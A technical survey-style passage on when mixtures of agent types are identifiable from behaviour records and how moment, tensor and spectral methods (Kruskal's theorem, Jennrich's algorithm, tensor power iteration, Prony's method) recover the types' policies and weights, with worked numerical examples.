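Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that 2K − 1 decisions are also enough when the decisions differ from one another. A yes-or-no decision separates the types if each type has a different probability of choosing yes. If a record contains at least 2K − 1 such decisions, the mixture is identifiable, and so are the types' policies at any other decisions in the record.

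They combine all the moments into one polynomial, with a variable x_l for each decision l:

C(x) = Σ_k w_k Π_l (x_l − p_kl),

where p_kl is type k's probability of yes at decision l. Multiplying out the products gives coefficients that depend only on the moments, so two populations with the same data have the same polynomial.

The proof removes one type at a time. Setting one variable to type K's probability of yes at a decision that separates the types makes that type's term zero. The other K − 1 terms remain, since no other type has the same probability there.

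We make the same substitution in the polynomial of a rival population. If one of its terms also becomes zero, both sides have at most K − 1 terms and the argument can start again with a smaller K. If none does, we set another variable to the probability of one of the rival's types, which removes a term from that side too. The smaller problem again has a unique solution, so the remaining types on the two sides must match at the decisions not yet used. But then substituting one of those shared probabilities at the start would have removed a term from both sides, which contradicts the assumption that no substitution does this. Each type beyond the first adds at most two decisions to the number needed, so 2K − 1 decisions are enough.

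When there are more than two actions, the bound depends on how the types differ. If no two types give any action the same probability, 2K − 1 decisions are still enough. If this holds for only one action at each decision, Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that 2K decisions are enough. Neither bound depends on the number of actions.

The same count can also work for the branching maze if each agent goes through it 2K − 1 times, acting independently each time given its type. The observer can treat a whole run as a single observation, with one possible value for each path, and turn it into a yes-or-no answer by tossing a coin whose weighting depends on the path. If every pair of types differs in how often it takes some path, almost any choice of weightings gives all the types different probabilities of yes, and the theorem then applies to the runs. The observer has to know which runs belong to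 the same agent, because runs taken separately would still fit one pooled policy.

### When routes overlap

Requiring a single decision to separate every pair of types is a strong condition. Gordon and colleagues write ζ for the smallest difference between any two types at an observed variable. Among K probabilities between 0 and 1, the closest two can be at most 1/(K − 1) apart. With five types, ζ is therefore at most 0.25, and it reaches that value only when the probabilities are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

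Agents with different goals usually do not come close to this. If several destinations lie to the left of a junction, everyone heading for one of them turns left. Suppose turning left is worth 0.9 more than turning right to one type of agent, and 0.8 more to another. At a temperature of λ = 1, soft-optimal agents of the two types turn left with probabilities 0.711 and 0.690. At λ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.99988 and 0.99966. Exact data would still reveal the difference, but it has shrunk to about 0.0002.

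Two types with different goals sometimes choose with exactly the same probabilities. Suppose two routes leave a fork and meet again after the same number of steps, and both types assign the same rewards along the way. Their goals beyond the meeting point may be quite different, but for each type, the long-run value of those goals adds the same amount to both routes. That value therefore cancels when an agent compares the routes and does not affect the choice, however large it is.

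Travellers at a station could be divided into four types by whether they are in a hurry and whether they are going north or south. Their choice between the stairs and the escalator depends only on hurry, because both lead to the same hall. Their choice of platform depends only on direction. Neither decision separates all four types, so the theorem about 2K − 1 separated decisions does not apply, however often the observer sees these decisions.

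The mixture may still be identifiable, because the two decisions together can separate the types. *Hadamard Extensions and the Identification of Mixtures of Product Distributions* (Gordon and Schulman, 2021) gives a more general condition for this. It starts with a matrix of the probabilities of yes, with one column for each type and one row for each decision. The matrix's Hadamard extension has a row for every subset of the decisions. Each entry is the probability that an agent of that type says yes at every decision in the subset, which is 1 for the empty subset.

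With some illustrative probabilities, the extension for one observation of each decision at the station is as follows.

| Decisions in the subset | Hurried, north | Hurried, south | Unhurried, north | Unhurried, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the stairs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Goes north | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Multiplying this matrix by the vector of mixing weights gives the moments. If its columns were linearly dependent, one could change the weights without changing any moment. Full column rank is therefore necessary for identifying a mixture whose weights are all positive. Here the columns are independent, since the determinant has absolute value 0.1764.

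If the policies are known, full rank ensures that they determine the weights, but if the policies are unknown too, the observer needs to see more behaviour. It is enough that, after any one decision is left out, the remaining decisions still contain two separate groups whose extensions both have full column rank. Gordon and Schulman credit this condition to earlier work with two colleagues, and say it is not known whether two such groups are strictly necessary. At the station, three observations of each choice meet the condition, because leaving out any one of the six still leaves two pairs that each contain a stairs decision and a platform decision. Six observations therefore identify the four types, although no single decision separates them all.

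They also give a simple check for full rank that requires only knowing which types act alike at which decisions. The extension has full rank if every group of k types has at least k − 1 decisions at which its members do not all have the same probability. This condition is not necessary when there are more than three types. The station has four types and only two decisions, so it fails the condition, but the matrix still has full rank.

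With three types, by contrast, a failure can make the mixture impossible to identify. Suppose the types act alike everywhere except at one fork, which each agent passes once. Every row of the extension is a combination of a row of ones and the row for the fork, so the extension has rank at most two. No amount of behaviour elsewhere would help, but five visits to the fork by each agent would identify the mixture if the three types turn left with different probabilities.

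### Kruskal's theorem and "almost all" policies

The bound of 2K − 1 allows for the worst case. Most sets of policies need far fewer decisions, as Allman and colleagues show with a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. It applies to three observations that are independent within each type. For each observation, write a matrix with one row per type, listing the probabilities of its possible values. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

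I_1 + I_2 + I_3 ≥ 2K + 2,

and all the weights are positive, then the mixture is identifiable.

In the running example, types A and B differ at all three decisions, so each Kruskal rank is 2. The three ranks add up to 6, which is exactly 2K + 2. Three yes-or-no decisions cannot satisfy the condition with more than two types, because a matrix with two columns has rank at most 2.

Allman and colleagues get round this limit by grouping decisions. Two yes-or-no decisions form one observation with four possible values, and three form one with eight. With three types, five decisions can be split into groups of two, two and one, whose ranks are usually 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the required 8. For general K, 2⌈log₂K⌉ + 1 yes-or-no decisions are enough for almost all policies, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up.

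| Number of types | Decisions needed in the worst case | Decisions sufficient for almost all policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 |
| 16 | 31 | 9 |

Having more actions further reduces the number of decisions needed. With nine actions, the base of the logarithm is 9, so three decisions are enough for almost all sets of up to nine types.

Four yes-or-no decisions are not enough to determine the separate policies of three types, even though they supply 15 equations for 14 unknowns. Allman and colleagues cite an example from the statistician Leo Goodman in which the distributions that three types can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions. Some of the equations repeat information in the others, so there are infinitely many solutions.

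Kruskal's approach can also give the worst-case count. Kasahara and Shimotsu quote Sidiropoulos and Bro's extension to n observations, which requires the Kruskal ranks to add up to at least 2K + n − 1. If each observation is a yes-or-no decision that separates every pair of types, each Kruskal rank is 2, so the condition becomes 2n ≥ 2K + n − 1, or n ≥ 2K − 1.

"Almost all" here means that if one drew every action probability at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. The exceptions satisfy certain polynomial equations, so they occupy no volume in the space of possible probabilities. Allman and colleagues conclude that identifiability problems are unlikely in practice, which is reasonable when nothing constrains the probabilities. But the policies of agents who pursue rewards are heavily constrained.

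A policy is the same at every visit to a state, and this constraint can increase the amount of behaviour needed. Five decisions are usually enough to determine the policies of four types whose probabilities are unrelated from one decision to the next, but if the types visit one state repeatedly, five visits are not enough in general and seven are needed. Gordon and Schulman call the repeated case very typical, even though it has zero volume in the space of unrestricted probabilities. Tahmasebi and colleagues make a similar complaint about genetic data, where most variables have exactly the same distribution in every sub-population.

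Rewards with few features constrain the policies more. A policy over 25 states with nine actions each has 200 free numbers, but if the reward is a weighted sum of three features and the temperature is known, the policy depends on only three. The possible policies then form a surface in a 200-dimensional space, and the whole surface could lie among the exceptions. In the example of the two routes that meet again, suppose the features describe only what lies beyond the meeting point. The types then act alike at the fork, whatever their feature weights. Drawing the rewards at random would not make the types differ there, although randomly drawn policies almost certainly would.

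Allman and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. Statisticians often assume that the mixing weights are known, for instance that they are all equal. The parameters that satisfy this assumption also form a set with no volume, so they had to prove separately that their result still holds on that set.

For soft-optimal agents, the rank condition holds for almost all rewards with a given set of features if the relevant determinants are nonzero for at least one choice of feature weights. This is because the agents' action probabilities are analytic functions of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. The determinants are built from these probabilities, so they are analytic too, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere.

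### Using many states

The counts so far treat decisions as a fixed list. Kasahara and Shimotsu combine the mixtures from different lists of states, which lets them identify many types from short records. In their model, each period consists of one state and one action. With X possible states and T periods, the number of equations grows like X^T, while the number of unknowns grows only in proportion to X. Ten states and three periods give at least 220 equations for the 59 unknowns of a two-type population.

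In Kasahara and Shimotsu's simple case, all K types share the same transition probabilities, and any state can follow any state and action. Three periods are then sufficient if two more conditions hold. First, there must be K − 1 states at which the types respond differently enough. This means that the K × K matrix whose rows each contain a 1, followed by one type's probabilities of a given action in those states, must be invertible. Second, there must be a state for which the probability of starting there and taking that action is different for every type. If there is no such state, Kasahara and Shimotsu need a fourth period.

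The invertibility condition can fail even when the types are distinct. If type C's action probabilities are always halfway between those of types A and B, then C's row is the average of their rows and the matrix is not invertible. The requirement about the start can also be hard to meet. If all types have the same starting distribution, some single state must separate every pair of them, which is the problem of overlapping routes again.

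The matrix also limits K to X + 1. Longer records raise this limit, because products of action probabilities at different states can serve as extra columns. With three states, three periods allow at most four types, while five periods allow up to ten. If there is only one state, the requirement is again 2K − 1 periods.

The simple case excludes policies that depend on the previous action, such as a tendency to repeat it. Under these policies, each action directly affects the next choice, so choices within a type are not independent even when the states are fixed. Kasahara and Shimotsu recover independence by looking only at trajectories that return to the same combination of state and action at periods one, three and five. Given the type, what happens at period two is then independent of what happens at periods four and six, because the agent returns to the same state and action in between.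 This method needs six periods, but they later describe a five-period version that holds only the second and fourth periods fixed.

Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in the six-period result. The result identifies the types' behaviour separately for each starting situation, but the types may be labelled differently from one situation to the next. Suppose it gives action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 in one situation, and 0.8 and 0.3 in another. The observer cannot tell from these separate results whether the type with 0.9 is the one with 0.8 or the one with 0.3, and so cannot reconstruct either type's full policy.

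Higgins and Jochmans close the gap and need only four periods. They combine each state and action into a single situation x and impose three conditions:

- For each x, make a table of the probabilities of passing through x at the second period, with a row for each situation at the third period and a column for each situation at the first. The table must have rank K.
- For each x, every pair of types must differ in the probability of some walk that leaves x and returns to it.
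- There must be one situation from which all types can reach every other situation, or which all types can reach from every other. The walk may differ from one situation to the next. This links the results, so that the types keep the same names throughout.

These conditions no longer require every type to start in every situation, situations to be reachable from one another in a single step, or a single transition to have a different, positive probability for each type. They also allow transition probabilities to differ between types. Higgins and Jochmans need no outside knowledge about how the types rank, such as which type has the higher average outcome at every x. Earlier work by Hu and Shum, which also used four periods, relied on such knowledge.

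One example has two types and three situations. The first type can never leave situation 1, and the second can never leave situation 2. From situation 3, both types can move anywhere, and both stay in 3 with probability 0.2, so staying there does not distinguish them. But the first type never goes from 3 to 1 and back, while the second does so with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The mixture is identifiable as long as some agents of each type start in the situation that traps the other type.

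The gain is useful when routes overlap. In another of their examples, two types of agent choose between two actions and move between two states, with the same transitions for both types. The policies can be determined even if the types act differently in only one state, provided that every transition is possible and the starting conditions give the table full rank. Walks through that state then have different probabilities for the two types, even if they start and end in the state where the types act alike.

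An observer can check the rank condition directly from the data. This check also detects the branching maze. Only one situation can come before any given x there, so the table has a single nonzero column and its rank is one, whatever the number of types.

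## How do moments and spectral methods recover the policies?

When a mixture is identifiable, only one set of policies and mixing weights fits the exact data, but we still have to compute it. Moment methods do this by solving equations that relate the policies and weights to the observed moments. Spectral methods are moment methods that arrange the moments in matrices and find the policies from eigenvectors or singular vectors. In the running example, with two types and three decisions, we can solve the equations by hand.

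### Solving the running example

Write c_12 for the covariance between the answers at decisions 1 and 2, and d_l for type A's probability of yes at decision l minus type B's. Each covariance is the product of the two weights and two of these gaps, so c_12 = w_A w_B d_1 d_2. The data give c_12 = 0.084, c_13 = 0.0504 and c_23 = 0.036. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels d_2 and d_3:

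c_12 c_13 / c_23 = w_A w_B d_1² = 0.1176.

To separate the weights from the gap, we need a moment that involves all three decisions. The third central moment, t, is the average over agents of the product of their three answers, after subtracting from each answer the overall share of yes at that decision. From the data,

t = 0.312 − 0.62 × 0.384 − 0.60 × 0.41 − 0.58 × 0.456 + 2 × 0.62 × 0.60 × 0.58 = −0.00504.

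Type A's probability of yes at decision l is w_B d_l above the overall share, and type B's is w_A d_l below it. Averaging the products over the two types therefore gives

t = w_A w_B (w_B − w_A) d_1 d_2 d_3.

If we square t and divide by the product of the three covariances, all the gaps cancel:

t² / (c_12 c_13 c_23) = (w_B − w_A)² / (w_A w_B) = 1/(w_A w_B) − 4.

The left-hand side is 1/6, so w_A w_B = 0.24. Two weights that sum to 1 and multiply to 0.24 must be 0.6 and 0.4.

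The squared gap at decision 1 is 0.1176/0.24 = 0.49. The type names are arbitrary, so let A be the type that says yes more often at decision 1, which gives d_1 = 0.7. The covariances c_12 and c_13 then give d_2 = 0.5 and d_3 = 0.3. All three gaps are positive and t is negative, so A must be the larger group. Its probability of yes at decision 1 is 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.9, and type B's is 0.62 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.2. The same calculation at decisions 2 and 3 gives 0.8 and 0.7 for A, and 0.3 and 0.4 for B.

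The weights depend on t, which is small and hard to estimate. With 10,000 agents, its standard error would be about 0.0012, nearly a quarter of t itself.

### A three-way table for K types

For more types, divide each agent's decisions into three groups and treat the answers within a group as one observation. Let X be a matrix with one column for each type, listing the probabilities of the possible values in the first group. Let Y and Z be the corresponding matrices for the second and third groups. Since the groups have no decision in common, they are independent given the type, and the share of agents with values i, j and l is

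T(i,j,l) = Σ_k w_k X(i,k) Y(j,k) Z(l,k).

These shares form a three-way table, or tensor, T, which is the sum of K tables, one for each type. Each of the K tables has rank one, meaning that every entry is the product of a number for its row, one for its column and one for its layer. Finding these K tables gives the policies and the weights.

When the data are trajectories, the entries of T are values of G for a fixed list of states. Every combination of actions along the list must be possible, or T will have missing entries.

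Three groups are necessary because a table with only two can be factorised in many ways. In *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012) note that spectral methods based on pairs of observations can find a subspace containing the types' parameters but cannot identify the parameters themselves.

### Jennrich's algorithm

The oldest way to split T into its K parts uses ordinary eigenvectors. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) traces this method to R. Jennrich, whose procedure Harshman reported in 1970. Chang applied it to models of evolution in 1996.

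Fixing the third group's value at l gives an ordinary matrix, T_l, which is one slice of the table. A weighted sum of the slices, with weights α_l, is

T_α = Σ_l α_l T_l = X D_α Y^T,

where D_α is a diagonal matrix with entries w_k Σ_l α_l Z(l,k). Only D_α depends on the choice of weights. Taking a second set of weights β and multiplying one matrix by the pseudo-inverse of the other removes Y:

T_α T_β^+ = X (D_α D_β^−1) X^+.

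The pseudo-inverse, marked +, is the ordinary inverse when the matrix is square and invertible. The equation says that the columns of X are eigenvectors of a matrix the observer can compute. The full algorithm is:

1. Choose α and β at random and form T_α and T_β.
2. Find the K eigenvectors of T_α T_β^+ whose eigenvalues are not zero. Rescale each one so that its entries sum to 1. These are the columns of X.
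3. Do the same with the transposes of T_α and T_β to find the columns of Y. A type has the same eigenvalue in both calculations, which shows which column of Y belongs with which column of X.
4. With X and Y known, T depends linearly on the products w_k Z(l,k). Solve for them. For each type, their sum over l is w_k, and dividing by w_k gives Z.

In the running example, each group can be a single decision. T_α covers only the agents who say yes at the third decision, and T_β covers everyone. The rows of T_α are (0.312, 0.098) and (0.072, 0.098), and those of T_β are (0.456, 0.164) and (0.144, 0.236). Then T_α T_β^−1 has rows (0.709, −0.077) and (0.034, 0.391). Its eigenvalues, 0.7 and 0.4, are the two types' probabilities of saying yes at the third decision. Its eigenvectors, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), are their policies at the first decision.

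Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade also use the table for all agents as T_β. They find the eigenvectors for one random α, then use them to diagonalise the matrices for K − 1 other choices of α. This puts the eigenvalues of all K matrices in the same order of types, and solving linear equations in these eigenvalues gives Z. If the eigenvalues for the first α are too close together, one can draw another α.

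### What the groups must contain

*Learning Mixtures of Smooth Product Distributions* (Kargas and Sidiropoulos, 2019) quotes conditions under which this algebra works. X and Y must have full column rank, so in each of the first two groups, no type's column may be a weighted sum of the others. Z must have Kruskal rank at least 2, which only requires that no two types behave identically in the third group.

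These ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, so Kruskal's theorem applies whenever the algorithm does. The theorem can also apply when the algorithm does not. With four types, Kruskal ranks of 4, 3 and 3 satisfy the theorem, but there may be only one group of full rank, and the algorithm needs two.

For almost all policies, the algorithm needs no more decisions than the theorem requires, because two groups of ⌈log₂K⌉ yes-or-no decisions can have full rank and one more decision can serve as the third group. If the agents visit only one state, a group of n visits has only n + 1 distinguishable values, so the algorithm needs two groups of K − 1 visits and one more visit, or 2K − 1 in all. At the station, each of the three groups needs one choice between the stairs and the escalator and one choice of platform, or six decisions in all.

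Larger groups quickly make T too big to estimate, since most combinations of answers become rare. One can instead stack individual decisions, so that each row of X stands for one action at one decision. Each entry of T then involves only three decisions, however many the groups contain. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues suggest assigning the decisions to three groups at random. This works with high probability if the differences between types are spread over many decisions. If a few decisions contain most of the information, one group may receive none of them.

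Stacking also fails in the station example. At each single decision, the difference between travellers going north and those going south is the same whether or not they are hurried, so the four columns of X are linearly dependent however many decisions one stacks. Combined answers avoid this problem. Among hurried travellers, 72% of those going north and 9% of those going south take both the stairs and the northern platform, a difference of 63 percentage points. Among unhurried travellers, the difference is 21 points.

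Stacking is particularly convenient in a random environment where any state can follow any state and action. The observer can use trajectories with three actions and let the rows of X be all state-action pairs. X then lists the complete policies, and Y and Z equal X. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so with S states and A actions the rank of X is at most S(A − 1) + 1. For 25 states and nine actions, this allows up to 201 types with linearly independent policies.

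### Whitening and tensor power iteration

When the three groups have the same matrix X, another method can use the symmetry. Write x_k for the kth column of X. The table for pairs of observations and the table for triples are

P = Σ_k w_k x_k x_k^T and T = Σ_k w_k x_k ⊗ x_k ⊗ x_k,

where ⊗ forms a table from all products of the entries. If the x_k were orthogonal to one another, the decomposition would be easy, but policies have no negative entries and usually overlap. Whitening is a change of coordinates that makes them orthogonal. As *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) describes, one finds a matrix W for which W^T P W is the identity matrix. To construct W, take the K eigenvectors of P with the largest eigenvalues and divide each by the square root of its eigenvalue.

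In the new coordinates, define v_k = √w_k W^T x_k. The sum of the K matrices v_k v_k^T is now the identity matrix in K dimensions, which is only possible if the v_k are orthogonal and have length 1. Applying W to all three sides of T gives a much smaller table of size K × K × K:

T_W = Σ_k (1/√w_k) v_k ⊗ v_k ⊗ v_k.

P no longer helps identify the vectors, because every set of K orthogonal unit vectors produces the same identity matrix. T_W determines which set is correct.

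The tensor power method finds the v_k one at a time. It starts from a random unit vector u, multiplies T_W by u along two of its three modes, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats with this new vector as u. If u = Σ_k c_k v_k, the new vector before rescaling is Σ_k (c_k²/√w_k) v_k. Repeated squaring makes the term with the largest |c_k|/√w_k dominate, so u soon converges to that v_k.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting coefficients are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Dividing each coefficient by the square root of its weight gives 1.03 and 0.95, a ratio of 0.92. Every round squares this ratio. After four rounds it is 0.26, and after seven it is 0.00002, so u is almost exactly v_A.

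Applying the table to v_k along all three sides gives 1/√w_k, which determines the mixing weight w_k. Reversing the whitening then gives the policy x_k. One subtracts that type's part from T_W, a step called deflation, and repeats the process to find the next type. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) notes that reversing the whitening requires the x_k to be linearly independent, so K cannot exceed the number of rows of X.

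With sampled data, T_W is no longer a sum of orthogonal parts, and an unlucky start can lead to a poor answer. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues therefore use several random starts for each type. They also show that the errors from each subtraction need not accumulate. Their method works even if all the weights are equal, whereas equal eigenvalues would leave a matrix's eigenvectors undetermined.

If the three groups differ, a linear transformation can make them match. In the running example, the observer replaces each yes at the first decision with 0.743 and each no with 0.314. The average is then 0.9 × 0.743 + 0.1 × 0.314 = 0.7 for type A and 0.4 for type B, which are the types' probabilities of yes at the third decision. The observer can calculate the replacement values without knowing the types, by multiplying the pair table for decisions 3 and 2 by the inverse of the pair table for decisions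 1 and 2. Transforming the second decision in the same way makes the whole table symmetric.

### Decisions that each agent makes only once

Whitening all the decisions together requires every entry of P, including the diagonal entries, which pair a decision with itself. If agents make each decision only once, the data do not contain those diagonal entries. In the running example, the missing entry for decision 1 is 0.502, the share of agents who would say yes both times if they faced it twice.

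*Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (Jain and Oh, 2013) treats this as a problem of filling in missing entries. P has rank K, so the entries that pair different decisions constrain the missing ones. The hand calculation already filled these in for two types. The covariances of two types form a rank-one matrix, so the missing entry c_11 must satisfy c_11 c_23 = c_12 c_13. This gives c_11 = 0.1176, and adding 0.62² gives the missing entry of P, 0.502.

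For K types, Jain and Oh write P as the product of two matrices, one with K columns and the other with K rows. They set the missing entries of P to zero and start from the leading eigenvectors of the result. Then they hold one factor fixed, choose the other by least squares so that the product fits the known entries, swap the factors' roles, and repeat. Once P is complete, they find the whitening matrix and use least squares again to find the K × K × K table that best explains the triples of distinct decisions. The power method then gives the policies and weights.

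The estimated probabilities may not sum to 1, and some may be negative. Jain and Oh raise any value below a small threshold to that threshold, then rescale. They also use half of the agents to estimate P and the other half for the triples, which keeps the errors in the two steps independent.

The method needs the differences between types to be spread across the decisions. If the only nonzero entry of P paired a decision with itself, the observer would see only zeros. The guarantee also requires the number of different decisions to grow at least as fast as K³, and faster if the policies are nearly dependent. This is far more behaviour per agent than identifiability requires, but every moment involves at most three decisions. Splitting the decisions into three groups also avoids pairing a decision with itself, but then each group must be enough to distinguish the types on its own.

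### Repeated visits to one state

Prony's method deals with the opposite situation, in which agents face the same yes-or-no decision again and again. Let p_k be type k's probability of yes, and let m_r = Σ_k w_k p_k^r be the share of agents who say yes on each of r visits, with m_0 = 1. Consider the polynomial with the types' probabilities as its roots:

q(x) = (x − p_1)…(x − p_K) = x^K + b_{K−1} x^{K−1} + … + b_0.

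Since q(p_k) = 0 for every type, the average of p_k^r q(p_k) over the population is zero as well. Multiplying out gives

m_{r+K} + b_{K−1} m_{r+K−1} + … + b_0 m_r = 0.

Taking r from 0 to K − 1 gives K linear equations for the K unknown coefficients. The observer solves them, finds the roots of q, and then finds the weights from another set of linear equations. The highest moment in the equations is m_{2K−1}, so each agent must make 2K − 1 visits. This is the smallest number for which the mixture is identifiable in general.

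If the agents in the running example meet the first decision three times, the moments are m_1 = 0.62, m_2 = 0.502 and m_3 = 0.4406. The equations are

0.502 + 0.62 b_1 + b_0 = 0 and 0.4406 + 0.502 b_1 + 0.62 b_0 = 0.

The solution is b_1 = −1.1 and b_0 = 0.18. The roots of x² − 1.1x + 0.18 are 0.9 and 0.2, and the average of 0.62 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

Prony's method becomes more sensitive to errors in the moments as K grows. Five types' probabilities are as far apart as possible at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Even then, if the types are equally common, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix in the equations is below 0.00001, so small errors in the moments can become more than 100,000 times larger in the coefficients.

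Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues (2021), in *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions*, extend the method to decisions that differ from one another. They use the other decisions to construct a substitute for a second visit, which they call a synthetic bit. In the running example, we want a formula a + b × (answer at decision 2) whose average is 0.9 for type A and 0.2 for type B. The observer does not know these targets, but the formula must match the answer at decision 1 in its overall average and in its average product with the answer at decision 3:

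0.62 = a + 0.60b and 0.41 = 0.58a + 0.384b.

This gives a = −0.22 and b = 1.4. Multiplying the formula by the answer at decision 1 and averaging over the agents gives −0.22 × 0.62 + 1.4 × 0.456 = 0.502, the same value a real second visit would give. For K types, the method uses K − 1 separated decisions to construct the substitute and another K − 1 to find its coefficients. Repeating the substitution gives the higher moments for Prony's method.

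### Trails of three states

Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *On Mixtures of Markov Chains*, use only the states, not the recorded actions that the methods above use. They treat each type k as a Markov chain in which M_k(i,j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. For agents in an MDP, this probability combines the policy π_k with the environment's transition probabilities P: M_k(i,j) = Σ_a π_k(a|i) P(j|i,a). Their data are trails of three states, such as i, j, l.

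For each middle state j, they arrange the trail frequencies in a matrix O_j with a row for each first state and a column for each last state. Given the type and the middle state, the first and last states are independent, so O_j has rank at most K. A single O_j has many factorisations, but the factors for different middle states overlap. The probability that an agent belongs to type k, starts in i and moves to j appears in the factors of both O_i and O_j. The algorithm uses this overlap in four steps:

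1. Factor every O_j with a singular value decomposition. This gives the true factors up to an unknown K × K matrix for each middle state.
2. Write the overlaps as linear equations and solve them. Only one unknown K × K matrix, common to all the states, remains.
3. Combine the results for two middle states into a matrix whose eigenvectors determine the unknown matrix, apart from scale and order.
4. Use the frequencies of two-state trails to find the scale.

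The algorithm requires at least 2K states, and every type must have some chance of starting in each of them. The equations in the second step must also have no more than K independent solutions. Gupta and colleagues prove that almost all sets of chains satisfy this last condition. Once the chains are known, linear equations give the policies if the actions in each state lead to linearly independent distributions over the next state.

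The third step fails when all types have the same starting distribution, as in the basic model of mixed trajectories. Its eigenvalues are ratios of each type's probabilities of starting in two different states. With a common starting distribution these ratios are all equal, so every vector is an eigenvector and the step gives no information. A trail of three states contains only two decisions, which are too few on their own, so the starting state has to provide the third piece of evidence. An observer with longer trajectories can take the trails from the middle, by which time the types will usually have different distributions over states.

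Adding the actions to the states does not solve the problem. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, point out that the method must then estimate S³A³ trail frequencies, which is more than 11 million for 25 states and nine actions. A second problem arises if the types share their transition probabilities, because the overlapping quantities are then proportional to w_k π_k(a|s) π_k(a'|s'). For linearly independent policies, the equations in the second step then have at least K² independent solutions instead of K. In that case, it is better to divide out the environment and apply Jennrich's algorithm to the three actions.

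Gupta and colleagues compared their algorithm with expectation-maximization (EM), which repeatedly adjusts a guess to make the data more likely. On simulated trails from three chains with six states, their algorithm's errors were usually 10–90% lower than EM's, and EM took over ten times as long. They also cut the listening histories of ten Last.fm users into trails through 25 musical genres and tried to tell which user each trail came from. EM was slightly more accurate on this task but much slower. In further simulations, their algorithm's errors were relatively high when there were exactly 2K states, and lower and more stable when there were more.

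### When the eigenvectors become unstable

All these methods have larger sampling errors when the types' policies are close. Suppose that two equally common types turn left with probabilities 0.711 and 0.690 at each of three similar forks. The covariance between two turns is 0.25 × 0.021², or about 0.00011. An estimate of it from 10,000 agents has a standard error of about 0.0021, almost twenty times larger. The estimated covariance could easily be negative, and the formula for the squared gap might then give a negative number.

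Even when no two types are alike, one policy may be nearly a weighted average of the others. T_β is then close to losing rank, and its pseudo-inverse magnifies the errors in T_α. Whitening has the same weakness because it divides by the square roots of P's eigenvalues, the smallest of which is then close to zero. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade prove an error bound that grows with the fourth power of X's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. The bound also grows as the distance between the two most similar types in the third group shrinks.

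The bound depends on that distance because the distance affects the eigenvalues. The error in an eigenvector is roughly the error in the matrix divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. In the running example, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.4. If they were 0.56 and 0.54 instead, the same error in the matrix would move the eigenvectors about fifteen times as far.

Soft-optimal policies can be nearly linearly dependent even when the rewards are quite different. At a high temperature, the probability of an action is almost a linear function of the reward. If each reward is a weighted sum of d features, the policies therefore lie close to a d-dimensional plane, and X has only about d + 1 non-negligible singular values. With three features, a fifth type's policy is nearly a weighted sum of the first four. At a low temperature, types that prefer the same actions become almost indistinguishable.

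Combining decisions can help with near-dependence, but it helps less at high temperatures. Suppose turning left is worth 1 more than turning right to one type, 1 less to another, and the same to a third. At a single fork, the indifferent type's probability of turning left is exactly halfway between those of the other two types at every temperature. At two forks, the indifferent type turns left both times with probability 0.25. The average for the other two types is 0.303 at temperature λ = 1, which makes the indifferent type easy to distinguish, but at λ = 10 the average is 0.2506, almost the same as the indifferent type's. Jain and Oh remark that spectral methods need well-conditioned tables, even though poor conditioning does not necessarily make the underlying problem harder.

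## How many trajectories and how much computation does recovery take?

The running example is an easy mixture because it has two types, neither is rare, and their policies differ clearly. The hardest quantity to estimate is the third central moment, t = −0.00504, which determines the mixing weights. It is the mean of a product whose standard deviation across trajectories is about 0.125. Averaging over N trajectories gives a standard error of about 0.125/√N, so reducing it to 20% of |t|, or about 0.001, takes about 15,000 trajectories. Estimating the covariance between the first two decisions to the same relative precision takes 190 trajectories.

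A 20% error in t has little effect here. If the covariances are exact, it changes the estimated weight of type A from 0.60 to 0.58 or 0.62, and A's estimated probability of yes at the first decision from 0.90 to 0.91 or 0.89.

The number of trajectories needed rises steeply as the types become more alike, because t contains the product of three gaps. Halving all three gaps divides t by eight but hardly changes the noise, so the same precision takes about 900,000 trajectories. If the types turn left with probabilities 0.711 and 0.690 at each of three forks, reaching that precision takes more than a trillion trajectories.

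### Learning a mixture and identifying it

According to Gordon and colleagues, *Estimating a Mixture of Two Product Distributions* (Freund and Mansour, 1999) raised the distinction between learning a mixture and identifying it. Learning a mixture means finding any mixture that predicts the data about as well as the true one. Identifying it means finding weights and policies close to the true ones, apart from the naming of the types. Identification implies learning, since types with nearly the right policies and weights make nearly the right predictions. But a mixture that predicts well can still have weights or policies far from the true ones, even in some cases where exact data would identify the true mixture.

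The two three-type populations that produce the same data over four visits to a state produce different data over five visits, but the probability of any event differs by at most 0.12 percentage points. Either population is therefore adequate for predicting five visits. Even the best statistical test would need about 1.8 million trajectories to identify the correct population 95% of the time.

The choice between them matters a great deal for recovering rewards. If the actions yes and no lead to the same next state, the difference in reward between them is λ log(π(yes)/π(no)).

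| Population | Share of agents | Reward for yes minus reward for no |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | −1.39λ |
| First | 63% | −0.41λ |
| First | 31% | +0.41λ |
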